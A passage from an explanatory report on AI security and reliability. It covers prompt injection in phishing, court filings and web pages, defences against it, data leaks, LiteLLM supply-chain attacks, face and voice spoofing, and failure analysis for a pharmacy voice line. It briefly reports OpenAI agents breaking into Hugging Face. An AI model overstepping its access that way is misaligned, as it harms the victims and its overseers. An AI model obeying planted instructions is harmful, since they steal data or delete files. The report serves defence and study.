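Attackers have begun to use such methods outside the laboratory. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails that target both the reader and the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). A plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, then hid more after being caught (Masnick, 2026, *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*). A Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, had warned about this a year earlier. A judge cannot see white text on a white background,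 but a program that summarises the brief will process it like any other sentence.

An attacker on the open web often doesn't need to break into anything, because a site's owner or anyone who contributes to its pages can plant instructions, as Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. To see how common this is, Google searched a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's researchers looked for known patterns, then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives, according to SecurityWeek.

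Google found many false positives, because much of the suspicious text came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. The base rate problem applies here too. A detector that wrongly flagged one page in 100,000 would produce 20,000 false alerts in a crawl of 2 billion pages.

Most of the genuine examples were pranks, simple experiments or attempts to influence search results, according to a summary on daily.dev. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away. A few pages contained instructions meant to steal data or make an agent delete files, but the methods were crude. The number of malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

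That increase shows growing interest among attackers, but the scan counted planted instructions, not assistants that followed them. It also left out social media and could not cover private email. Because it began with known patterns, it would tend to miss the new and careful attacks that do best in competitions.

### What the defences do and what they cost

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions that arrive in emails and web pages. This doesn't slow the assistant down, and it probably explains much of the difference between companies' models. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore every such instruction. Meta trained SecAlign 70B specifically to resist prompt injection, and attackers in the competition still beat it. A model that ignores all instructions in documents is also less useful, because users often want an assistant to follow them, such as the steps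 in a repair manual.

A filter checks incoming text and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Against the stronger attacker, Anthropic's filter cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Such a filter is useful when an attacker gets only one or two attempts, but it offers much less protection against someone who can keep trying. It also needs extra computing and can block harmless text, such as an article about prompt injection.

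A second filter can check what the agent is about to do. Anthropic combines the two in what it calls auto mode. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without these safeguards and none did with them. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. But attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so a safer estimate counts only the 110 scenarios and gives an upper limit of about 3% of scenarios. The test also used another fixed set of attacks, first developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7.

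Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training won't be enough, and call for systems that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do next. One way is to use separate models to plan the task and to read the untrusted text. For the inbox, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan to fetch the new emails, rate each for urgency and list the urgent ones. A second model with no tools processes the emails one at a time and may return only a rating. Ordinary software carries out the plan and shows the user the list.

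The fake marketing email can still get itself a high rating. It can't mark the deadline reminder as read, because the plan contains no such step. It also can't keep the reminder off the list, because the second model never processes the two emails together. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

These restrictions make the assistant less flexible. It can no longer handle a request such as "do whatever Anna asks in her email", because the first model would need to read Anna's email to write the plan. Processing each email separately also takes more model calls. When an agent books travel or writes code, its next step often depends on what the last page contained, so the restrictions may rule out much of what makes it useful.

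A simpler option is to limit what a single task can combine. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An assistant that only summarises an inbox doesn't need permission to change it. Withholding that permission would stop the fake email from getting the reminder marked as read, but the email could still cause the assistant to leave the reminder out of the summary. For a task that involves both confidential files and strangers' emails, the software can block all contact with outside addresses, including through image links, which would have closed the route that EchoLeak used.

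Such limits take little work to build, but they make the assistant less convenient. Someone who wants to answer an email has to start a separate task or confirm the reply, and may soon ask for an assistant with fewer restrictions. Companies should still add these limits before they spend much on filters, because a block on outside addresses works equally well no matter how many times an attacker tries.

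## Data leaks, tampered software and faked identities

Attackers can often compromise an AI product without hijacking its language model. In 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried a prompt injection on the chatbot that screens job applicants for McDonald's. When that failed, they found a login page and guessed the password. Other attackers tamper with the software an AI product is built from, or get past a face or voice check with a copy of someone else's face or voice. These are attacks on AI systems, whereas the "marked rise" that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 concerns attackers using AI against systems of every kind.

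### How chats and recordings get out

Chatbot companies store conversations, transcription services store recordings, and companies that check identities store images of faces and passports. Most of this data is kept in ordinary databases and leaks in the same ways as other data. For example, an employee uses a weak or reused password, an engineer leaves a database open to anyone who finds its address, or a user shares a transcript with "anyone with the link" and the link reaches people it wasn't meant for.

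Data also commonly leaks through logs, because engineers copy data into them to investigate faults. In March 2026 LiteLLM (2026), which makes a widely used program for connecting applications to AI services, reported such a leak in its product. Customers could add a check that inspected each request. If the check returned the whole request, LiteLLM's software could write it to the logs, including the secret keys that customers use to log in to AI services. Anyone with access to the logs could then read the keys. LiteLLM does not know how long the leak had existed.

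### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, where Paradox.ai's chatbot, Olivia, collects applicants' contact details and the shifts they can work. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, researchers describe how they typed "123456" as both username and password on a login page for Paradox staff and became administrators of a test restaurant.

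They applied for a job at the test restaurant and looked at how the site fetched their application. The site requested the record by number, and theirs was about 64,185,742. When they requested a record with a lower number, the server returned another applicant's name, email address, phone number and home address, along with a token for logging in as that person. The server checked that they were logged in, but not whether they were allowed to see that record. Engineers call this fault an insecure direct object reference.

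The password alone would have exposed little, since the test restaurant's only staff were Paradox employees. The record fault was much worse because anyone with an ordinary restaurant account could have used it to read applications to every other restaurant, so changing the password would not have been enough.

The researchers put the number of exposed applicants at more than 64 million. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and held no personal information. If so, fewer than half of the records identified anyone. Since some people will have applied more than once, the number of people affected may have been well under 32 million, which is still a very large leak. Paradox also says that the researchers opened only seven records, five of them with personal details, and that nobody else had used the test account since 2019.

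Paradox disabled the login within two hours of the researchers' report on 30 June 2025 and soon fixed the record fault. It admitted that its penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, had never found the problem.

Paradox presented the flaw as limited to one client, but Krebs on Security (2025) found wider password problems. That June, malware on a Paradox developer's own device had stolen hundreds of passwords, many of them nearly identical. At one point the developer had used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large clients. A modern computer can try all 10 million such numbers almost at once. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked. The company had passed two demanding security audits in 2019 but said its contractors did not have to meet the same standards at the time.

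### A hospital meeting in Ontario

Patients' details leaked from an Ontario hospital in September 2024, though nobody had attacked it. A doctor had left the hospital in June 2023, but the organiser of a regular meeting about liver patients never took him off the invitation. He had signed up with his personal email address, against hospital policy, so the meetings stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription tool that can read a user's calendar and join online meetings.

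On 23 September the tool joined the meeting without him and recorded the doctors discussing seven patients. The doctor himself had not attended since he left, as Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. The tool then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to all 65 people on the invitation. The hospital learned of the recording only because of that email, and might never have found out if the tool had sent its notes to the doctor alone.

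The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes how the hospital tried to contain the breach. The hospital told the recipients to delete the email, and 53 confirmed doing so or said they had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital, so the list probably included former colleagues besides the doctor. The hospital also told the doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not reply. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly.

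The hospital has since blocked such tools on its own network, but this would not have prevented the leak, because the tool was connected to a former employee's personal account. Two of the commissioner's recommendations would have prevented it: removing people from calendar invitations on the day they leave, and requiring a virtual lobby where the host must admit each participant by hand. However, a busy host may admit everyone without reading the names. Tests of approved scribes, like the ones Ontario ran for its purchasing list, don't protect against a tool the hospital never approved.

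### How a tampered package reaches a user

Programmers build most software from packages, ready-made components they download from public stores. Most AI developers use the language Python, whose main store is PyPI. A single command fetches a package and any other packages it needs, and it fetches the newest version unless the programmer specifies one. If someone has tampered with that version, its code runs on the programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions. Plug-ins carry the same risk, and so do model files in formats that can contain program code as well as a model's numbers.

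Attackers tampered with LiteLLM's package twice in 2026. The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system fetched it without specifying a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) adds that the scanner ran in the environment that held the passwords for publishing new releases. The attackers stole these passwords and published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March.

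The malware ran on installation, collected passwords and keys, and sent them to the attackers. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first complaint arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff say the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, since PyPI runs the store and quarantined the package itself.

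During that time, the malicious versions got more than 119,000 downloads, or nearly 800 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The number of victims is unknown because many downloads come from automated systems that reinstall the same package all day.

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, was the first organisation to publicly confirm that the attack had affected it. It said it was "one of thousands of companies" hit (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ says it took about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The gang claims that three of those were video interviews and identity documents, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor would not discuss the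 claim, and it is unclear how the gang got the data.

### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers got in again in October by another route. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the sequence of events, with times in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | An employee accidentally publishes a file containing the master key to LiteLLM's system for running AI agents |
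| Soon after | LiteLLM removes the file and lists the key for cancellation, but nobody cancels it |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key and finds a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, then steals two engineers' tokens |
| 21 October, from 10:08 | The attacker makes the release system build from a copy of the code under a nearly identical name |
| 11:39 | The release system publishes version 1.107.0, with malware, on PyPI |
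| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM's images on Docker Hub, a second store, are clean again |

The key worked for more than four months after LiteLLM knew it had leaked. Deleting a published key is not enough, because someone may already have copied it. The GitHub token was meant to let agents propose changes to the code, but it gave far more access than that required because it belonged to the account that owned everything.

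A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another engineer had started. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

### Signatures, pinned versions and inventories

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. This protects users against an attacker who has stolen only the password to a package store, as happened in March. LiteLLM admits that in October its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature was genuine and checking it did not help. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with short-lived ones, which are harder to steal,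 but an attacker who controls the release system could still get a valid signature.

Pinning means naming the exact version to install. Adding a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, makes the installer reject a file that has changed. Everyone who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM avoided both attacks. Labels such as "latest" or "main-stable" don't count as pins, because the publisher can move them to another file. In October, both labels pointed to the malicious image for a time.

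A pinned program also keeps its old faults. For example, LiteLLM's version 1.100.0 had a memory bug that took down a customer's service in September, and anyone who had pinned that version would have kept the bug until they changed the pin. One compromise is a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old. Both attacks on LiteLLM were over within three hours, so a cooldown that long would have avoided them. Cooldowns also delay urgent security repairs, so PyPI recommends letting those through. The method works only if somebody finds the malware before the cooldown ends, but it doesn't depend on other customers getting infected, because researchers scan new packages automatically.

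An inventory of software components is usually called a software bill of materials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes it as a "nested inventory", which lists each package, the packages inside that package, and so on. The inventory doesn't block anything, but it lets a company find out in minutes whether it runs version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, which may have come with another product. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an inventory for AI systems, which add to the ordinary software list. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the guidance to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

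Checking who published a file helps against copycats. In May 2026 somebody put a fake version of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model, on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the fake copied the original's description almost word for word and came with a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that it topped the site's trending list within 18 hours, with 240,000 downloads and 667 likes. Most of the likes came from automated accounts, so the download count may be inflated too. Users could have noticed that the account name was "Open-OSS" instead of "openai".

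### Getting a fake past a face or voice check

Unlike a stolen password, a stolen face or voice can't be changed. If the gang is telling the truth about Mercor, it has people's faces, voices and passports, which together are much of what a remote identity check requires.

When someone opens a bank account on a phone, the app often asks for a picture of their passport and a selfie, and face recognition software compares the two. A photograph of the passport holder also gets a high similarity score because it shows the right face, so more accurate software does not stop an impostor from using one. Voice checks, which compare a caller's voice with a stored sample, have the same weakness because voice-cloning software can imitate a person from a recording of their speech.

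In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a printed photograph, a screen or a mask, or plays a recording into a telephone. In an injection attack, which is unrelated to prompt injection, the attacker feeds the checking software a synthetic video in place of the camera's picture.

Liveness tests try to confirm that a real person is present at that moment. Passive tests need nothing from the user and look for the grain of paper, the pixel pattern of a screen, the edge of a mask, or the traces that loudspeakers and voice-cloning software leave in sound. Some phones also measure depth, which exposes a flat photograph. Active tests require the user to turn their head or read out random digits. A recording can't respond to such a request, but software that generates a face or voice live may be able to.

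An injected video has no paper grain and no screen in front of the lens, so the app also has to check that the pictures came from the phone's own camera, for instance with a signature from the phone's hardware.

### Fakes accepted and real people rejected

Testers report two error rates for a liveness test. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of fakes that the test accepts as real. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of real people it rejects as fakes. Testers should calculate the first rate separately for each kind of attack. If a test accepts none of 100 printed photographs but 20 of 100 masks, the average is 10%, but an attacker who knows this will wear a mask and get through 20% of the time.

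In September 2023, the US standards institute NIST published results for 82 passive programs from 45 developers, which it had tested on nine kinds of presentation attack. Some programs were good at detecting two or three kinds, but none detected all nine. Combining programs gave better results than using the best one alone.

Researchers regularly hold an open contest, ASVspoof, for systems that detect fake voices. Each system is scored by its equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to reject real voices as often as it accepts fake ones. In the 2024 round, the best system scored just under 3% when teams could use outside training data, and nearly 9% when they could use only the organisers' data. At 3%, a bank that takes a million calls from real customers would reject 30,000 of them and still accept 3 in 100 fakes.

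Both results are limited evidence about the best products of late 2026, because fakes and detectors have improved since and neither test covered injected video or phones with depth sensors. But they show that a detector's performance depends heavily on the type of fake, so a vendor's figure for printed photographs doesn't indicate how well its product detects masks or cloned voices.

### Why stricter tests lock out more real users

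Liveness tests also use a threshold, and some real people score poorly. A cheap camera, a dark room or a scratched lens can make a real face look as flat and blurred as a photograph of one, and a bad phone line can make a real voice sound synthetic. A stricter threshold stops more fakes but also rejects more of these people.

Suppose a bank runs a million checks a month and 1,000 of them are fakes. The error rates in the table are invented.

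| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fakes accepted | 10% | 1% |
| Share of real people rejected | 1% | 5% |
| Fakes that get through | 100 | 10 |
| Real people rejected | 9,990 | 49,950 |

The strict threshold stops 90 more fakes but turns away about 40,000 more real customers, or about 444 for each extra fake. Because fakes are rare, about 98% of the people it rejects are real customers. That many false rejections may be acceptable for large transfers, but hardly for balance checks.

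Letting people try again helps less than it would if each attempt were independent. Three independent tries would cut the share of real people rejected under the strict threshold from 5% to about 0.01%, while raising the share of fakes that get through from 1% to 3%. But someone with an old phone will probably fail all three times for the same reason, and an attacker can use each try to improve the fake.

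A bank can avoid part of the tradeoff by requiring a phone the customer has already registered, in addition to a face or voice match. A thief with stolen videos doesn't have that phone. Customers who fail the check still need another way in, such as visiting a branch, and that route has to be as secure as the first. If the bank instead asks them for their date of birth and address, attackers will fail the face check on purpose to reach the easier questions.

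## How engineers find, contain and repair failures

A pharmacy phone line that takes refill requests by voice can mishear a drug, accept the wrong caller, go offline or follow a planted instruction. Kinney Drugs, a chain in Vermont and New York, introduced such a line in May 2026, with an AI assistant named Burt. Customers complained of delayed medicines and wrong refill information, according to VTDigger (2026). One said Burt often called to propose refills she didn't need, and that she approved them because the calls caught her off guard. In July the chain went back to its touch-tone menu. The complaints don't show how often Burt was wrong or which part of the system was at fault.

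Pan and colleagues argue that engineers can answer such questions about AI with the routine they use for other machines. Engineers define failure and the operating conditions, list the ways the system can fail, test it, monitor it in use, record each failure, fix the cause and test again.

### Writing down what counts as a failure

Suppose a small pharmacy chain gets 200 refill calls a day. Its AI phone line asks for the caller's name and date of birth, looks up the patient's prescriptions, listens for the name of the drug, reads the request back and puts it in a queue. A pharmacist looks at each request before filling it.

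Before launch, the chain writes what Pan and colleagues call a reliability case. This short document states the line's purpose, the conditions it must handle, what counts as a failure, the evidence that failures are rare enough, and which changes would make that evidence out of date. The line handles refills of existing prescriptions, in English. New prescriptions and medical questions go to a person. A failure is a request queued with the wrong drug, strength or patient; a disclosure to the wrong caller; or a call that reaches neither the line nor a person. The chain will accept one wrong request in 1,000 calls.

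Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it is unsure and passes the case to a person. A phone line that transferred every call would fully meet that standard, so the chain also limits transfers to, say, 15% of calls.

### The failure analysis table

Staff then go through a call step by step and list what could go wrong, a method called failure mode and effects analysis. Pan and colleagues suggest looking beyond the individual parts. The speech model may work while the line skips the read-back, acts without permission, or leads the pharmacist to assume the software has already checked the dose.

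The ratings in the table are invented and run from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice in time.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Detection | Safeguard | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard drug | 8 | 8 | 3 | Accept only drugs on the patient's list; read back name and strength | Pharmacist phones the patient |
| Wrong caller accepted | 7 | 4 | 7 | Send a code to the phone number on file | Caller shows identification at the counter |
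| Service down | 5 | 5 | 1 | Automatic test call every five minutes | Touch-tone menu |
| Planted instruction | 9 | 2 | 9 | Let the line read only the caller's record and add only to the queue | Switch the line off and recheck the queue |

An attacker could plant the instruction in a free-text field, such as a delivery note that customers fill in on the chain's website.

Frequency ratings should come from data where possible. *Using Risk Models to Improve Safety with Dispensing High-Alert Medications* (Cohen, Smetzer and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often American pharmacies made mistakes with warfarin, a blood thinner. Data entry errors led to the wrong dose in 1.83 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and the wrong patient received the drug in 1.22. These estimates date from 2007 and 2008 and rest mostly on the judgement of nine pharmacy staff, not on a count of errors. They are still a reminder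 that the people a voice line replaces also make mistakes.

Staff can also overlook frequent failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared three years of incident reports with the failures that two English hospital teams had listed when they analysed the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant reports, nine described failures that the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. The pharmacy's equivalent is a refill that the line confirms but never puts in the queue. A team that reads the complaint log before it draws up the table is more likely to include this failure.

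### Why statisticians object to the priority number

Teams usually decide what to fix first by multiplying the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The next table adds a minor failure, in which the line gives callers outdated opening hours.

| Failure | Severity, frequency, detection | Priority number | Severity-first code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong caller accepted | 7, 4, 7 | 196 | 747 |
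| Misheard drug | 8, 8, 3 | 192 | 883 |
| Outdated opening hours | 3, 8, 8 | 192 | 388 |
| Planted instruction | 9, 2, 9 | 162 | 929 |
| Service down | 5, 5, 1 | 25 | 551 |

The wrong drug ties with the wrong opening hours, and both rank above an attack on patients' records.

The ratings are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. Wheeler (2011) notes in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that the 1,000 combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products. On the car industry's own scales, a safety hazard and a flaw in a car's finish can both score 360. Shebl and colleagues add that equal changes in a rating have unequal effects on the score. Raising both severities by one point adds 64 to the score for the opening hours and 24 to the score for the misheard drug.

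Wheeler prefers to write the three ratings side by side as a code, with severity first, as in the last column. Sorting by this code puts the planted instruction at the top and the opening hours at the bottom. But it also ranks a severity 8 failure that happens once a decade above a severity 7 failure that happens every day.

Despite these objections, many teams still multiply the ratings. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) called the method easy to apply but "seriously flawed". The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy, keeps it "for consistency and convenience". The ratings are good enough for a first sorting. Once the chain has measured real rates, it can multiply those instead. If the line mishears 4% of 200 daily calls, it mishears eight requests a day, and the number that reach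 patients depends on how many the checks miss.

### Testing before launch

Drug names need the most test calls. In *τ-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) had voice agents phone simulated callers to collect a missing detail, such as a date, an address or a drug name. To pass a task, an agent had to succeed on an ordinary line, on a noisy line, and with a caller who interrupted and restarted. The agents passed 60% of the date tasks but only 1.7% of the drug-name tasks, or one in 60. A text agent passed every task, so the difficulty lay in hearing and correcting the words. The pharmacy's line has an easier task because it only has to choose among the few drugs on the patient's list, while the agents in the test had no list.

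A fixed script that told the agents exactly how to ask, spell, read back and correct raised the share of all tasks that succeeded under all three conditions by 14 to 31 percentage points, and made calls 21 to 28 seconds longer. Without the script, when the agents checked a wrong value, they ended up with the right one only 24% to 37% of the time, although the simulated callers corrected them. Often they repeated the mistake or invented a replacement.

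*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes similar trouble in telecom call logs, where systems often misheard phone numbers that real callers gave in the requested format. This led to repeated questions and transfers to staff. Mishearing can also cause identity checks to fail. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), twelve voice systems completed the identity check in 60% to 93% of test calls.

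The chain should break down its results by group. If 90% of callers are under 75 and the line handles 99% of their calls correctly, it can fail a fifth of the older callers and still average 97%. Each small group needs enough calls of its own to measure its failure rate. By the rule of three, after 50 calls without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Showing that a group is within the chain's limit of one wrong request in 1,000 takes about 3,000 calls without a failure. Ray and Barres found gaps of 15 to 28 points between the voices each agent understood best and worst, and no agent checked more carefully with the voice it understood worst.

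Engineers should also cause failures on purpose. They can cut the connection to the prescription database in the middle of a call, delay its reply, or remove the drug's strength from a record. The phone line passes the test if it tells the caller it can't finish and transfers the call, and fails if it confirms a refill that never reached the queue.

Repeating the same tests reveals failures that a single run misses. In Ray and Barres's study, one agent using the fixed script attempted the same 200 tasks three times under ordinary conditions. It succeeded on 74.5%, 75.5% and 77% of them, but only 103 tasks (51.5%) succeeded all three times.

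Finally, the chain needs testers who act as an adaptive attacker. They might start with the delivery note and rewrite it after each failed attempt, until the line follows it or they reach an agreed limit on attempts.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose callers miss 10% of misheard drug names at the read-back and pharmacists miss 5%. We would then multiply the two rates and expect five of every 1,000 misheard requests to get past both checks. At eight misheard requests a day, that is 0.2 wrong requests per 1,000 calls, well within the chain's limit.

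Now suppose that 40 of the 1,000 wrong requests involve two similar names on the same patient's list, such as hydralazine for blood pressure and hydroxyzine for itching. Both checks miss all 40, because the caller hears the name they expect and the pharmacist sees a valid prescription. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Among the other 960, callers miss 60 and pharmacists miss 10, but almost never the same ones. About 41 wrong requests now get through, eight times as many as predicted. Each check misses as many as before, but the line now makes about 1.6 errors per 1,000 calls, which exceeds the limit.

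Hospitals have long used double checks to catch medication errors. *Independent Double Checks*, from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), cites a study in which a second person caught 95% of dispensing errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. It warns that the two checkers must work separately, and that a confusing label can mislead both even when they do. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) describes a study by Westbrook and colleagues, who watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks but rarely did them independently, and the researchers found no significant link between required double checks and fewer errors.

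AI models that check each other's work have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 language questions to nine models from seven families. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. If *k* models have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

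independent votes. Here *φ* was 0.391, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Similarly, Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI checks on agents' actions missed 5.2% of dangerous actions together where multiplication predicted 1.1%, while a fixed rule paired with an AI check came close to its prediction.

A different kind of check would therefore help the pharmacy more than having a second AI model listen to the same recording. The line could add what the drug is for ("your blood pressure tablets"), and ordinary software could flag a refill that isn't due yet.

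### Watching for drift

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs or surroundings that makes a system less accurate. The pharmacy might start selling a drug with an unfamiliar name, or take over a branch whose customers have a different accent. The line would become less accurate even if nobody had changed the software.

The chain can count how many read-backs callers reject each day. With 200 calls a day and a normal level of eight, chance alone often produces 5 or 11, so an alarm that goes off at 11 would be useless. An alarm at 17 would rarely be false but would miss a lasting rise to 12. A cumulative sum detects small rises by adding them up:

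S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − target − slack).

Here *x*(*t*) is the day's count, the target is 8, and the slack of 2 keeps ordinary variation from building up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a good month doesn't offset a later bad week. The chain sets the alarm to go off when the sum exceeds 10.

| Day | Rejected read-backs | Count − 8 − 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7 | −3 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 11 | +1 | 1 |
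| Wednesday | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Thursday | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| Friday | 12 | +2 | 5 |
| Saturday | 14 | +4 | 9 |
| Sunday | 11 | +1 | 10 |
| Monday | 13 | +3 | 13: alarm |

Five slightly bad days in a row look alarming, even though no single day does. The sum was last at zero on Wednesday, so the change probably began on Thursday. With these settings, a false alarm would happen roughly once every year or two, and a lasting rise to 12 would set off the alarm within about a week.

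The count includes only mistakes that callers notice. If a fault made the line skip the read-back, rejections would drop to zero and the sum would stay at zero, so the chain needs a second sum for unusually low counts. Someone should also listen to a random sample of calls each week.

### Repairing and testing again

The alarm doesn't show what went wrong, but the chain can contain the problem before it finds the cause. It switches refills to the touch-tone menu and has pharmacists recheck every request made since Thursday. Pan and colleagues recommend matching the response to the severity of the risk, from extra logging to pausing the system or isolating it completely. Giving callers outdated opening hours, for example, would not justify shutting down the line.

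Engineers then sort the rejected calls by drug, branch and software version. If most of them followed an update to the speech model on Wednesday night, the chain restores the old version and adds the misheard calls to its permanent test set, so that a later update can't bring the fault back unnoticed. The chain also records the failure, its severity, the versions in use, the number of calls, the cause and the repair. Engineers call this a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system.

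According to Pan and colleagues, any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for new tests of the parts it affects. The tests for the pharmacy line might be as follows.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Speech model | Drug names and numbers, by group of callers and with noise; silence |
| Language model | Everything, including repeated runs and new attacks |
| Prompt | Identity check, read-back, transfers and attacks |
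| Prescription database or another tool | Broken-tool tests, permissions, and whether each request reaches the queue |
| List of drugs | New names, and old names that sound like them |

Engineers should be more suspicious of small prompt changes than they usually are. A sentence that asks the line to be brief could make it skip the read-back. The model's provider can also change which version it runs. In Yang's study, a provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version from the one requested. The chain should therefore log which version handled each call, and at first send only a small share of calls to a new version.

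Engineers can judge whether a repair worked by checking whether the failure rate fell, but chance can easily mislead them. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test cars in California left self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile fell by about 14% a month at Pony AI and 7% at Cruise. At Waymo it fell by 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variation in the monthly counts, the researchers could not distinguish this from no change.

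### What companies have to report

The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), so they will add little to public knowledge of how often AI fails.

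These laws leave out even some serious events. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's law didn't cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A pharmacy that sends out the wrong drug because its phone line misheard a name doesn't have to report the error under any of these laws, though the ordinary rules on pharmacies and medical privacy still apply.

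The EU's AI Act has a broader duty to report incidents, but most of it has not taken effect. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists incident reporting among the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A refill line might not belong to either group. The postponement doesn't affect developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who already have to report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office will also receive serious incident reports for the AI systems it supervises, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These include systems built on the provider's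 own general-purpose model.

### Does the routine reduce failures?

There is little evidence that the whole routine reduces failures. Pan and colleagues, who recommend it, describe their main controls for agents as sound practice without "quantified effects on field reliability". Most of the studies they cite use simulated tasks or deliberately planted faults.

Research on failure analysis in health care, where it has a longer history, doesn't settle the matter either. Cohen and colleagues used a model to predict that more counselling for patients, a second check of the data entry, barcodes and alerts that staff can't easily bypass would prevent the most pharmacy errors, but they did not measure errors before and after such changes. The analysis also takes time that staff often don't have. In a six-month hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed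 19 topics and completed eight, and lack of time stopped seven of the others.

The evidence is better for some individual steps. The fixed script in Ray and Barres's test clearly helped, though only with simulated callers. Monitoring can at least shorten a failure. Kinney Drugs, for example, withdrew its phone assistant within about three months because customers complained.

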